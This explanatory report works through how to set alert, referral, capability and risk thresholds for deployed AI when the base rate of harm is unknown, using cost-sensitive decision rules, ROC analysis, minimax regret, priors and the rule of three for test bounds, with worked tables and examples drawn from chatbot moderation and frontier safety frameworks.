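# Choosing Numeric Risk Thresholds for Deployed AI When Base Rates of Harm Are Unknown

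## What is a risk threshold, and why does an unknown base rate make it hard to choose?

In risk management, a threshold is a value, set in advance, at which somebody acts. Smoke detectors, spam filters and nuclear plant safety rules all use them. Companies that run AI systems need thresholds to decide at what score to stop a conversation, how much evidence justifies calling the police, how capable a model may become before it needs stronger protection, and how large a chance of disaster is too large. The usual methods for choosing these numbers start from how often the harm occurs, but nobody knows this for many of the AI harms that worry people most.

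### Four thresholds around one chatbot

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when one of them seems to be planning violence. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Some of these systems are classifiers, which sort text into categories, typically by giving it a score. Trained staff then read the flagged conversation in context. They may dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation. In the most serious cases, OpenAI notifies the police.

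That chain starts when a case reaches the *alert threshold*, the score at or above which a detector flags it for blocking or review. The company running the detector sets this threshold. Lowering it sends reviewers more of the dangerous conversations, but also many more from novelists, historians and people frightened by the news. The right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm.

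A later threshold is the *referral threshold*, the strength of evidence at which a company passes a user's case to the police or another authority. OpenAI sets this one too, with advice from mental health and behavioural experts, and states it in words: it refers a case when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Somebody still has to judge how probable an attack must look to meet that description. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that in June 2025 the company banned the account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. It did not tell the police, because reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account on the same evidence.

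A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in the model itself, whoever is using it, that triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or size of harm, such as classifiers, access controls and security measures. Developers set these thresholds for their own models, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks covers a model that can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI treated GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model, as "High" in biology as a precaution. Running a test turns such wording into a number. Anthropic registered in advance that a twofold improvement in experts' laboratory protocols would count as a signal, and its model Claude Opus 4.5 then produced a 1.97-fold improvement. Anterola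 and colleagues point out that the trials were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 may be noise.

A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the probability and severity of harm that someone will accept. If a system exceeds it, the developer has to reduce the risk or keep the system off the market. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, points to aviation, where regulators set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Few comparable limits exist for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the developers promised to say which risks they would find intolerable, which left them to choose the limits. California's law SB 53 sets a severity but not a probability. As Anterola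 and colleagues summarise it, the law defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage.

Most developers use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). Capability thresholds are attractive because a laboratory can measure what a model is able to do. Setting a risk threshold requires knowing how many people will try to misuse that ability and how many of them will succeed, which the laboratory can't measure. The Frontier Model Forum gives the lack of historical data as one of the main reasons risk thresholds are so hard to set for AI.

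### Reading a detector's results

The missing quantity is the *base rate*, the share of all cases (conversations, users, or hours of operation) in which the harm occurs. For example, suppose a chatbot holds 1,000 conversations, ten of them harmful, and a detector sorts them as follows:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

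The base rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1 percent. *Recall* is the share of harmful cases that the detector flags, here nine out of ten, or 90 percent. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 99 out of 990, or 10 percent. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here nine out of 108, or about 8 percent, so a reviewer would read eleven harmless conversations for every harmful one.

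If harmful conversations were ten times as common and the detector stayed the same, it would flag 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so half of its flags would be right. If they were ten times rarer than in the table, it would flag nine harmful conversations and 999 harmless ones out of 10,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. Blocking a user because of a flag might be defensible in the first case but not in the second. Someone who doesn't know the base rate doesn't know which case they are in, and testing the detector on a prepared set of examples won't tell them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

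The operator also never sees the whole table. Reviewers read the 108 flagged conversations and confirm nine as harmful, so the operator can calculate precision, but nobody reads the other 892. If 41 of those were harmful instead of one, the flagged row would look the same, but the base rate would be 5 percent and recall only 18 percent. The operator would not know that it had missed most of the harmful conversations.

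Published counts often don't show how common a harm is. OpenAI passed more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities between July and September 2026, but did not give the number of users or conversations behind them (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Neither figure is a base rate, because each counts only the cases that a detector found and that then met a threshold for referral. Either figure could double because the harm doubled or because OpenAI lowered the threshold.

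The base rate also depends on the unit being counted. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01 percent of messages did. The two figures describe the same traffic but differ by a factor of seven. The lower one is the relevant base rate for a detector that scores single messages.

### Why the base rate may be unknown

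People can be ignorant of a base rate for four quite different reasons, and what helps with one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the base rate is unknown because the event has not happened yet. The standard AI example is a biological attack that a language model helped to make possible. Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at "effectively zero in the modern era". A record with no successful attacks is consistent with a true rate of zero, but also with a success once in several decades, and these two rates call for different capability thresholds. More years without an attack narrow the range of plausible rates slowly, while every new model changes the rate being estimated. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes catastrophic AI risks in general as having limited real-world exposure, with evidence that comes mainly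 from capability tests and expert assessment.

In other cases the events do happen and nobody detects them. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. According to O'Leary, the company discovered the account only after the attacker's name became public. Without the attack, it would probably never have been found. We can't tell from one such discovery how many others remain. Similarly, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that scams, blackmail and intimate imagery made with AI are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and how severe these harms are remain limited.

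Cybercrime gives some idea of how large the gap can be. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, while Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion a year in worldwide damage, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure is global and includes spending on defence, so unreported crime can't explain all of the thirtyfold difference. Even so, a threshold based only on reported losses would greatly underestimate the harm.

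A base rate can also change while people are measuring it, because models improve and users adapt. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) deliberately takes many of its baseline figures from the preceding two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI, because the baseline is meant to represent a world without AI help. A company that used the same figures to set an alert threshold today would be relying on outdated information about attackers. Users also respond to the threshold. Someone whose request is refused may rephrase it or open another account, and the rate the company measured before it installed the detector then no longer holds.

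*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports 149 recorded AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats all three figures as severe underestimates. The rise could come from more dangerous systems, more people using them or more diligent recording. The counts aren't enough to distinguish these causes without a figure for total use.

Finally, the harm may not be well defined. OpenAI estimates that 0.15 percent of weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The estimate depends on where the company draws the line between healthy engagement and a worrying pattern, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships and obligations. Moving that line changes the rate even if no user behaves differently. Specialists also disagree on related questions. When clinicians judged whether the chatbot's answers on mental health, suicide and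 emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time. That figure does not carry over directly, because they were judging the answers and not the state of the user. But disagreement on about one case in four is a lot when the thing to be measured affects one or two users in a thousand. Reading more conversations won't resolve this, because someone still has to decide what counts as harm.

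### Counts, judgement and deep uncertainty

People use the word "probability" both for a measured frequency and for the judgement they rely on when they have no measurement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains the difference. A researcher can estimate how often an AI system diagnoses a disease correctly by checking a random sample of its diagnoses, then calculate a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample. Someone else can check the result with another sample. A judged probability expresses how uncertain an assessor is, given the available evidence, such as test results, experience, or a model of how the harm might occur. It may be a range, such as 1 to 5 percent, when a single value would imply more knowledge than the assessor has. An expert's estimate of a 2 percent chance that a novice with a chatbot's help will release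 a pathogen is a judgement of this kind, because it isn't calculated from a sample of novices.

Anterola and colleagues contrast risk estimates for cyberattacks with those for biological attacks. Cyberattacks leave breach reports and catalogues of software flaws, so data can correct a wrong estimate. Biological attacks offer no observed outcomes to check against, so the numbers are "structured expert priors", a prior being the probability somebody assigns before seeing the data. The contrast is sound, but cyber estimates also rely on judgment. The paper's own cyber calculations use attack volumes and success probabilities that Anterola and colleagues chose as illustrations. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also combines data with judgment. It uses historical frequencies where it can find them, and then a specialist reviews each model and can typically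 get it changed. Most published figures for AI risk are probably similar combinations, and a figure's precision doesn't show how much of it comes from data.

Experiments can inform a judgement about the base rate, but they don't replace it with a count. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by RAND, an American research institute, in which teams planned biological attacks using either a language model or the internet alone. The trial found no statistically significant difference in the viability of the plans. This is useful evidence about the models of the time, but a viable plan is still several steps short of an attack, and the trial did not measure how many people would attempt one.

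Sometimes people disagree about more than the threshold. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses "deep uncertainty" for situations in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to assign, or how to value the possible outcomes. Biological misuse of AI meets all three conditions. Researchers disagree about whether better information matters much while laboratory skill and access to materials remain the bottleneck, and about how fast automation is reducing that bottleneck. There is no record from which to estimate the probabilities. Even people who agreed on how the system works and on the probabilities could still differ over how much useful help for biologists they would give up to avoid a small chance of mass death.

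The base rate of violent planning on ChatGPT is a milder case of uncertainty. Outsiders don't know the rate, but OpenAI could learn a good deal about it by having staff read a random sample of unflagged conversations, though this would intrude on users' privacy. Treating the rate as deeply uncertain would be an excuse for not reading that sample.

Where uncertainty is deep, acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for better data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Planners for climate change and natural disasters can use robust decision making in such conditions, testing each option against many plausible futures instead of relying only on the most likely one. A capability threshold chosen this way would have to give tolerable results whether attackers turned out to be rare or common. Ziosi and colleagues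 consider the method's suitability for frontier AI largely untested.

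## How do the costs of misses and false alarms determine an alert threshold?

If an operator knew how probable harm was in each conversation, it would only need to compare the cost of a false alarm with the cost of a miss to decide which conversations to flag. A false alarm wastes a reviewer's time and may hurt the user, while a miss lets the harm happen. Deriving the standard rule for weighing these costs shows where an unknown base rate causes problems.

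### From two costs to a threshold

Write C_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a false positive), C_FN for the cost of a miss (a false negative), and p for the probability that a particular conversation is harmful, given everything the detector has picked up. Flagging costs something only if the conversation is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the conversation alone costs something only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of that is p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

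p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is one half. If a miss is worse, the threshold is lower. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is probably legitimate. The loss from fraud grows with the payment, so each payment can have its own threshold. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes the same for costs that vary by case. By the same reasoning, a chatbot operator should flag possible help with a pathogen at a much lower probability than possible help with a parking scam.

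Suppose a miss costs $10 million and a false alarm costs $50. The threshold is 50 / 10,000,050, or about 1 in 200,000. An operator following the rule would flag even a conversation that is almost certainly harmless, because a review costs far less than a miss.

This version of the rule assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. More generally, C_FN is the cost of missing a harmful conversation minus the cost of catching it, and C_FP is the cost of flagging a harmless conversation minus the cost of letting it through. All of these costs must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan found that a well-known set of German loan data violates this requirement, because it assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good borrower and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. A chatbot operator could make a similar mistake by assuming that every flag prevents the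 harm. If nine out of ten blocked users carry on with another chatbot, catching them saves only $1 million on average, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 20,000.

### Where the base rate enters

Most detectors don't output p. They output a score, which shows how much a conversation resembles the harmful examples. To get from the score to p, the operator needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if the conversation is harmful than if it is harmless. Bayes' theorem says that the odds of harm after seeing the score equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds beforehand come from the base rate, so the rule becomes: flag when

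likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_FP / C_FN).

In the example, C_FP / C_FN is 0.000005. Suppose we apply the rule to a detector whose scores for harmless conversations follow a bell curve, and whose scores for harmful ones follow a bell curve of the same width centred three standard deviations higher. This is a good detector, because given one conversation of each kind, it scores the harmful one higher 98 percent of the time.

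| Base rate | Required likelihood ratio | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05 | 31% | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 5 | 2.1% | 83% |
| 1 in 100 million | 500 | 0.02% | 28% |

All three rows use the same costs and the same detector. A required ratio of 0.05 means flagging a conversation even when its score is twenty times more typical of harmless conversations than harmful ones, whereas a required ratio of 500 means failing to flag most harmful conversations.

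Engineers and doctors often read the same result off the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, which came out of post-war radar research, according to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025). The curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly flags a few more harmful conversations and a few more harmless ones. The slope of the curve at that point is the share of all harmful conversations added divided by the share of all harmless ones added. This slope is also the likelihood ratio of the newly flagged conversations. The threshold that best balances misses against false alarms is therefore the one where the slope equals the required likelihood ratio. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) gives this formula, which signal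 detection researchers derived in 1954.

Elkan also worked out how to correct a detector's probabilities when the base rate in use differs from the one in training. Suppose engineers train a detector on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and it gives a conversation a 99 percent probability of harm. If the real base rate is 1 in a million, the corrected probability is about 1 in 10,000, well above the threshold of 1 in 200,000. If the base rate is 1 in 100 million, the corrected probability is about 1 in a million, which is below the threshold, so the operator should leave the conversation alone. The correction assumes that harmful conversations look the same in use as in training, which is doubtful when people are trying to evade the detector.

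### What a wrong base rate costs

The next table gives the total cost of misses and false alarms per million conversations, using the imaginary detector.

| True base rate | Threshold set for 1 in 10,000 | Threshold set for 1 in a million | Threshold set for 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $22 million | $169 million | $716 million |
| 1 in a million | $15 million | $2.7 million | $7.2 million |
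| 1 in 100 million | $15 million | $1.1 million | $0.08 million |

An operator who assumes a base rate of 1 in a million when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 pays nearly eight times as much as necessary. Overestimating the rate can be worse in relative terms, but it wastes less money because false alarms can never cost more than $50 per conversation. This is a reason to favor a lower threshold when the base rate is uncertain, but it doesn't determine how much lower.

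The same problem arises in medicine, where the gaps between base rates are much smaller. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, apply one cost ratio and one fairly weak hypothetical test to tuberculosis in several populations. At the American prevalence of 5 in 10,000, the threshold with the lowest expected cost flags 1.6 percent of healthy people and finds 14 percent of the sick. At the prevalence in Zambia's Lusaka province, 87 in 10,000, it flags 78 percent of healthy people and finds 96 percent of the sick. In practice, people often don't adjust the threshold. Swets and colleagues describe HIV tests that kept the same thresholds for groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. If costs stayed constant, the best slope on the ROC curve would fall from about 3,000 to nearly 1 across that range.

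The better the detector, the less the choice of threshold depends on the base rate. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, set a threshold for a monitor that predicts when GPT-2 small, an old and tiny language model, will confuse two people's names. He assumed that a miss costs $50, a false alarm costs $0.42, and the model errs in 2 percent of queries. The same threshold stayed cheapest for error rates from 0.5 to 10 percent because the monitor separated errors from correct answers almost perfectly, leaving few borderline scores for which the base rate would matter. A detector for violent intent is unlikely to separate cases this well, because a novelist and a murderer may type the same sentence.

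### Rules that don't ask for the base rate

Several rules let an operator choose a threshold without knowing the base rate, but they give very different thresholds for the same detector and costs. For each rule, the last column shows the base rate at which the cost rule would have picked the same threshold.

| Rule | False positive rate | Recall | Equivalent base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman-Pearson, false positive rate capped at 1% | 1% | 75% | 1 in 2.4 million |
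| Minimax, any base rate possible | 92% | over 99.99% | 1 in 31 |
| Minimax, base rate between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 | 31% | 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Minimax regret, same range | 16% | 98% | 1 in 42,000 |
| Prior with equal weight on the three base rates | 19% | 98% | 1 in 30,000 |
| Budget of 1,000 alerts per million conversations | 0.1% | 46% | 1 in 24 million |

The Neyman-Pearson rule caps one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. Scientific tests usually cap false positives at 5 percent, a convention that *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) describes as longstanding. An operator needs only a sample of harmless conversations to cap false positives, and these are easy to find when harm is rare.

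The sample used to set the threshold has to resemble real traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set several monitors to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts from one public collection of chatbot conversations. On a second collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6 percent. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per message or per conversation. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines a false alarm as an alarm at any step of a safe sequence, which is the right definition for a monitor that runs continuously. If each message has an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, a harmless conversation of 50 messages has a 39 percent chance of at least one.

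Even with a perfect sample, a cap on false alarms leaves misses uncontrolled, and *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) warns that the uncapped error can be large. An operator with a 1 percent cap would flag the same 10,000 harmless conversations per million whether harm had disappeared or become a hundred times more common. In the example, the cap would let through a quarter of the harmful conversations, which would cost about $250 million per million conversations if the base rate were 1 in 10,000. Capping misses at 1 percent instead would mean flagging a quarter of harmless conversations, and it would require a representative sample of harmful ones, which nobody has for a new harm.

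*Minimax* means choosing the threshold whose worst case is least bad. For any fixed threshold, the expected cost changes in a straight line as the base rate goes from zero to one, so the worst case is always at one end. The minimax threshold makes the expected cost equal at both ends, and therefore the same at every base rate. This protects the operator from not knowing the base rate, but it flags far too many harmless conversations. The operator flags 92 percent of them, as if one conversation in 31 concealed a $10 million harm. *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions* (Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro, 2007) gives an example where the pessimistic assumption is a base rate of zero instead of a high one. A company planning a marketing campaign by minimax may have to assume that it has no potential customers.

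Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues prefer *minimax regret*, which minimises the largest possible regret. Regret is how much more a threshold costs than the best threshold for the true base rate. With no limits on the base rate and no cost for correct decisions, as here, the rule gives the same absurd answer as minimax. It becomes useful once the operator can rule out extreme base rates. For base rates between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, minimax sets the threshold as if the highest rate were true, while minimax regret also takes into account the money wasted if harm is very rare. Minimax regret flags about half as many harmless conversations as minimax, and costs at most about $8 million more per million conversations than the best possible threshold.

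Under minimax regret, the alert threshold depends mostly on the limits set for the base rate. Raising the upper limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 increases the false positive rate from 16 to 38 percent, so an operator who chooses a high upper limit to be safe also chooses a threshold that produces more false alarms.

Someone willing to assign probabilities to the possible base rates can use a *prior*. Because the expected cost is linear in the base rate, only the average of the prior matters for a threshold that the operator sets once. With equal weight on 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 100 million, the average is about 1 in 30,000, far above the middle value, and nearly all of it comes from the highest rate. Even a 1 percent chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 adds as much to the average as being certain that it is 1 in a million. So the threshold depends mainly on the probability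 the operator assigns to the worst plausible rate, about which there is usually the least evidence. One advantage of a prior over the other rules is that the operator can revise it as live data come in.

Finally, the operator can set an *alert budget*. If reviewers can read 1,000 conversations per million, the operator flags the 1,000 with the highest scores. This requires no estimate of costs or the base rate, and it guarantees that somebody will be available to read the alerts. But it treats the number of reviewers as fixed. If the base rate were 1 in 10,000, the reviewers would catch 46 of the 100 harmful conversations, and reading one more conversation would prevent over $100,000 of expected harm for $50. If the base rate were 1 in 100 million, the reviews would cost $50,000 and prevent about $46,000 of expected harm, so the operator would do slightly better with no detector. *Adaptive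 Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) combines a resource limit with the cost-based threshold, so it still accounts for costs.

Each of these rules amounts to a guess about the base rate, as the last column of the table shows, so I would not expect any of them to give a sensible threshold for an operator with no information at all. Minimax regret and priors are better than the rest in one respect, because the operator has to state the guess openly as a range or a set of weights.

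### What does a miss cost?

Somebody has to choose the $10 million figure used so far, and the choice is partly a moral one. As Kaivanto and Steel recount, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the evidence people should demand depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, accepting that a drug contains no lethal ingredient should take more evidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

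Economists usually price deaths by asking what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. This figure is called the value of a statistical life, and American regulators use values of roughly this size. Because it describes small risks spread over many people, it doesn't measure what anyone would accept in exchange for being killed.

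Which costs the operator includes can matter more than how precisely it measures them. Kaivanto and Steel report a cost analysis of lead poisoning tests in which the direct medical cost is $1,463 for a child correctly diagnosed and $63 for a child whose poisoning the test misses, because the missed child gets no treatment. On those figures alone, the cheapest policy would be never to diagnose anyone. Adding indirect costs, such as the effect on the child's future earnings, raises the total to $4,361 for a diagnosed child and $6,159 for a missed one, which makes testing worthwhile. A company that counted only its own legal and reputational losses could underestimate the cost of a miss in the same way, since most of the harm falls on other people.

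Catastrophes cause a different problem because their cost dominates the calculation. At $10 million per death, an attack that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. With a false alarm still at $50 and a base rate of 1 in 100 million, the required likelihood ratio drops from 500 to 0.0005, and the operator would have to flag about 85 percent of harmless conversations. The required ratio would climb back to 5 only if the base rate were as low as 1 in a trillion, which no record or experiment could distinguish from 1 in a billion.

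Part of the mistake is pricing every miss at the worst outcome. Most people with bad intentions who ask a chatbot about pathogens will never manage an attack. If one such conversation in a million led to the $10 trillion disaster, and flagging would have prevented it, the expected cost of a miss would be $10 million again. This makes the rule usable, but the one-in-a-million figure is as much of a guess as the base rate. The threshold depends on their product, so a thousandfold error in either has the same effect.

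The $50 figure is also not plausible at that scale. It may be a fair estimate of the cost of one unnecessary review, but a service that interrupted 85 percent of its users would soon fail, and the users would lose its benefits. For harms this large, it may make more sense to keep the dangerous ability out of the model than to monitor individual conversations for it.

### What does a false alarm cost, and who pays?

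Reviewers' wages are the part of C_FP that is easy to estimate. C_FP also includes harm to the wrongly flagged user, who may lose privacy or an account, or be visited by the police if the case goes further. Swets and colleagues make the same point about HIV tests. Manufacturers originally chose the tests' thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false positive wastes a pint of blood, and the thresholds did not change when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. In medical examinations for insurance, a false positive can have lifelong consequences.

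An operator can set several thresholds on the same scale, with stronger actions at higher probabilities, as Swets and colleagues suggest. Suppose a private review of a harmless conversation costs $50, but wrongly banning the user costs $5,000. At a base rate of 1 in a million, the required likelihood ratio is 5 for the review and 500 for the ban, assuming each would prevent the same harm. False alarms also make reviewers less attentive, so each additional one costs more.

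### Objections to putting a price on harm

Feng, Zhou and Tong (2020), in *Imbalanced classification*, write that assigning these costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral". These are separate complaints.

Setting the costs is hard, but often less hard than it looks, because the rule needs only their ratio. An operator can ask how many harmless conversations it would be willing to review to stop one harmful one. The costs don't have to be in dollars. In a screening example from the National Academies, a false positive costs 0.05 years of life, because it can lead to risky surgery, and the other figure in the ratio is 0.5. If 10 percent of the population is ill, the best threshold is where the ROC curve has a slope of 0.90. People may disagree by a factor of ten about the cost of a miss, but that is much smaller than the factor of 10,000 between the base rates in the running example.

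Feng and colleagues mention that an operator can avoid choosing the costs by setting the ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost equal to the ratio of harmless to harmful cases. The base rate then cancels out, and the operator flags whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds 1. But if a false alarm costs $50, this method assigns a miss a cost of about $500,000 when harm occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, and $5 billion when it occurs in 1 in 100 million, even though the same harm is no worse when it is rarer.

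People who find it immoral to price a death may prefer to choose a threshold directly. Kaivanto and Steel show that this still implies a price, because given the detector and the base rate, one can work backwards from any threshold to the cost ratio that would justify it. An operator that caps false positives at 1 percent, when the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and a false alarm costs $50, is acting as though a miss costs about $42,000. If the miss is a death, few people would defend that figure. Kaivanto and Steel add that one can't infer anyone's motives from this calculation, since people also choose thresholds out of convenience or habit. But it does undermine the idea that leaving the price unstated shows more respect for life.

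The objection about fairness is harder to answer, because adding up costs ignores who bears them. At a base rate of 1 in a million, the threshold with the lowest total cost flags about 25,000 harmless conversations for every harmful one it catches. Flagging still lowers the total cost because 25,000 false alarms at $50 each cost much less than one miss at $10 million. But the people who bear the $50 cost never agreed to it, and some, such as crime writers, will bear it repeatedly.

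An operator can limit the false positive rate for moral reasons and minimise expected cost within that limit. In the example, a limit of 0.1 percent would spare about 20,000 people per million conversations from a wrongful flag but raise the total cost of errors by about $2.7 million. Whether that is a good trade depends on how a flag affects the person who receives it.

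## What can tests show about a harm that has never or hardly ever occurred?

Using minimax regret requires an upper limit on the base rate, and choosing a prior requires some idea of how plausible high rates are. Tests can supply a limit even if they find no harm, because a system that often did harm would probably have done some during the tests. How low the limit is depends mainly on the number of tests.

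### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in a share p of conversations. A company runs n test conversations, each typical of real use and independent of the others. Each is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all of them are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. Statisticians conventionally rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5 percent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

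(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n.

This is the *rule of three*. It gives a 95 percent *upper confidence bound*, the highest rate of harm still compatible with the data at that level of confidence. If many companies used this method, the true rate would lie below the bound at least 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent is not the probability that this particular model's rate of harm is below the bound, which would require a prior to calculate.

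If 10,000 test conversations produce no harmful answer, the bound is 3 in 10,000. For a chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day, that still allows 30,000 harmful answers a day, though the true number could also be zero. To lower the bound to one harmful answer a day, the company would need 300 million clean test conversations, equal to three days of its traffic. Justifying the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 in the minimax regret example would take 30,000 clean conversations.

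Public safety tests are usually much smaller than this. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security firm APIsec, calculates that a model that refuses all of them could still comply with 0.57 percent of such requests. Kaur also examines how well a clean result distinguishes a given harm rate from one half as high. A run of 520 clean answers is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5 percent as if it is 1 percent, but only about 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000. Even 100,000 clean answers shift the odds by less than a factor of two once the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000.

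Kaur audited eight test suites and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. For the rare harms, a somewhat bigger benchmark would make little difference, and the case for safety has to rest on other evidence.

### When a few tests fail

The same reasoning works when some tests produce harmful answers. The upper bound is then the rate of harm at which we would see the observed number of harmful answers, or fewer, only 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call the result a *Clopper-Pearson* or exact interval, because it uses the actual probabilities of each count. The more familiar bell-curve formula is unreliable when harmful answers are so rare. If 20 tests produce none, it gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that the system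 is perfectly safe.

| Harmful answers in 10,000 tests | Harmful answers a day at the observed rate | Harmful answers a day at the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 170,000 |

The upper bound is nearly five times the observed rate after one failure, but only 1.7 times after ten. A two-sided interval splits the 5 percent between its two ends, so its upper limit is slightly higher. The interval runs from 4.8 to 18.4 in 10,000 for ten failures, and its upper limit for no failures is 3.7 in 10,000 instead of 3.

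A single failure can greatly increase the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the exact interval to control software for a simulated robot. Showing with 90 percent confidence that the software fails less than 5 percent of the time takes about 45 trials if none fail and, by the same formula, 77 if one does. *CORE-RL* suggests running more trials only while a pass still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the ordinary exact interval assumes the number of trials was fixed in advance. Someone who stops as soon as the bound looks good enough will pass unsafe systems more often than the 90 percent confidence level implies.

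Some bounds remain valid however often the tester looks at the results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses one for a slightly different quantity, the probability that the next session will show a kind of failure that no test has yet shown. A standard estimate of this probability is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of sessions. If three kinds have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the estimate is 3 in 3,000. If every known kind has appeared many times, the list is probably nearly complete. To check its bound against the true value, the paper draws samples of 3,000 from a collection of 4,961 coding sessions whose failures are all known. A company testing a new model can't make this check because it doesn't know the true value.

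### What a prior adds when nothing has happened

An operator choosing an alert threshold would rather have a probability for each possible base rate than a bound. Bayes' theorem gives these probabilities, but after a clean test they depend heavily on the prior. The next table applies three priors to the same 10,000 clean conversations.

| Prior | Expected harmful answers a day | 95% upper limit |
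|---|---|---|
| Every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Every order of magnitude from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100 equally likely | 760 | 4,300 |
| Even chance that harm is impossible, otherwise every rate equally likely | 1 | 0 |

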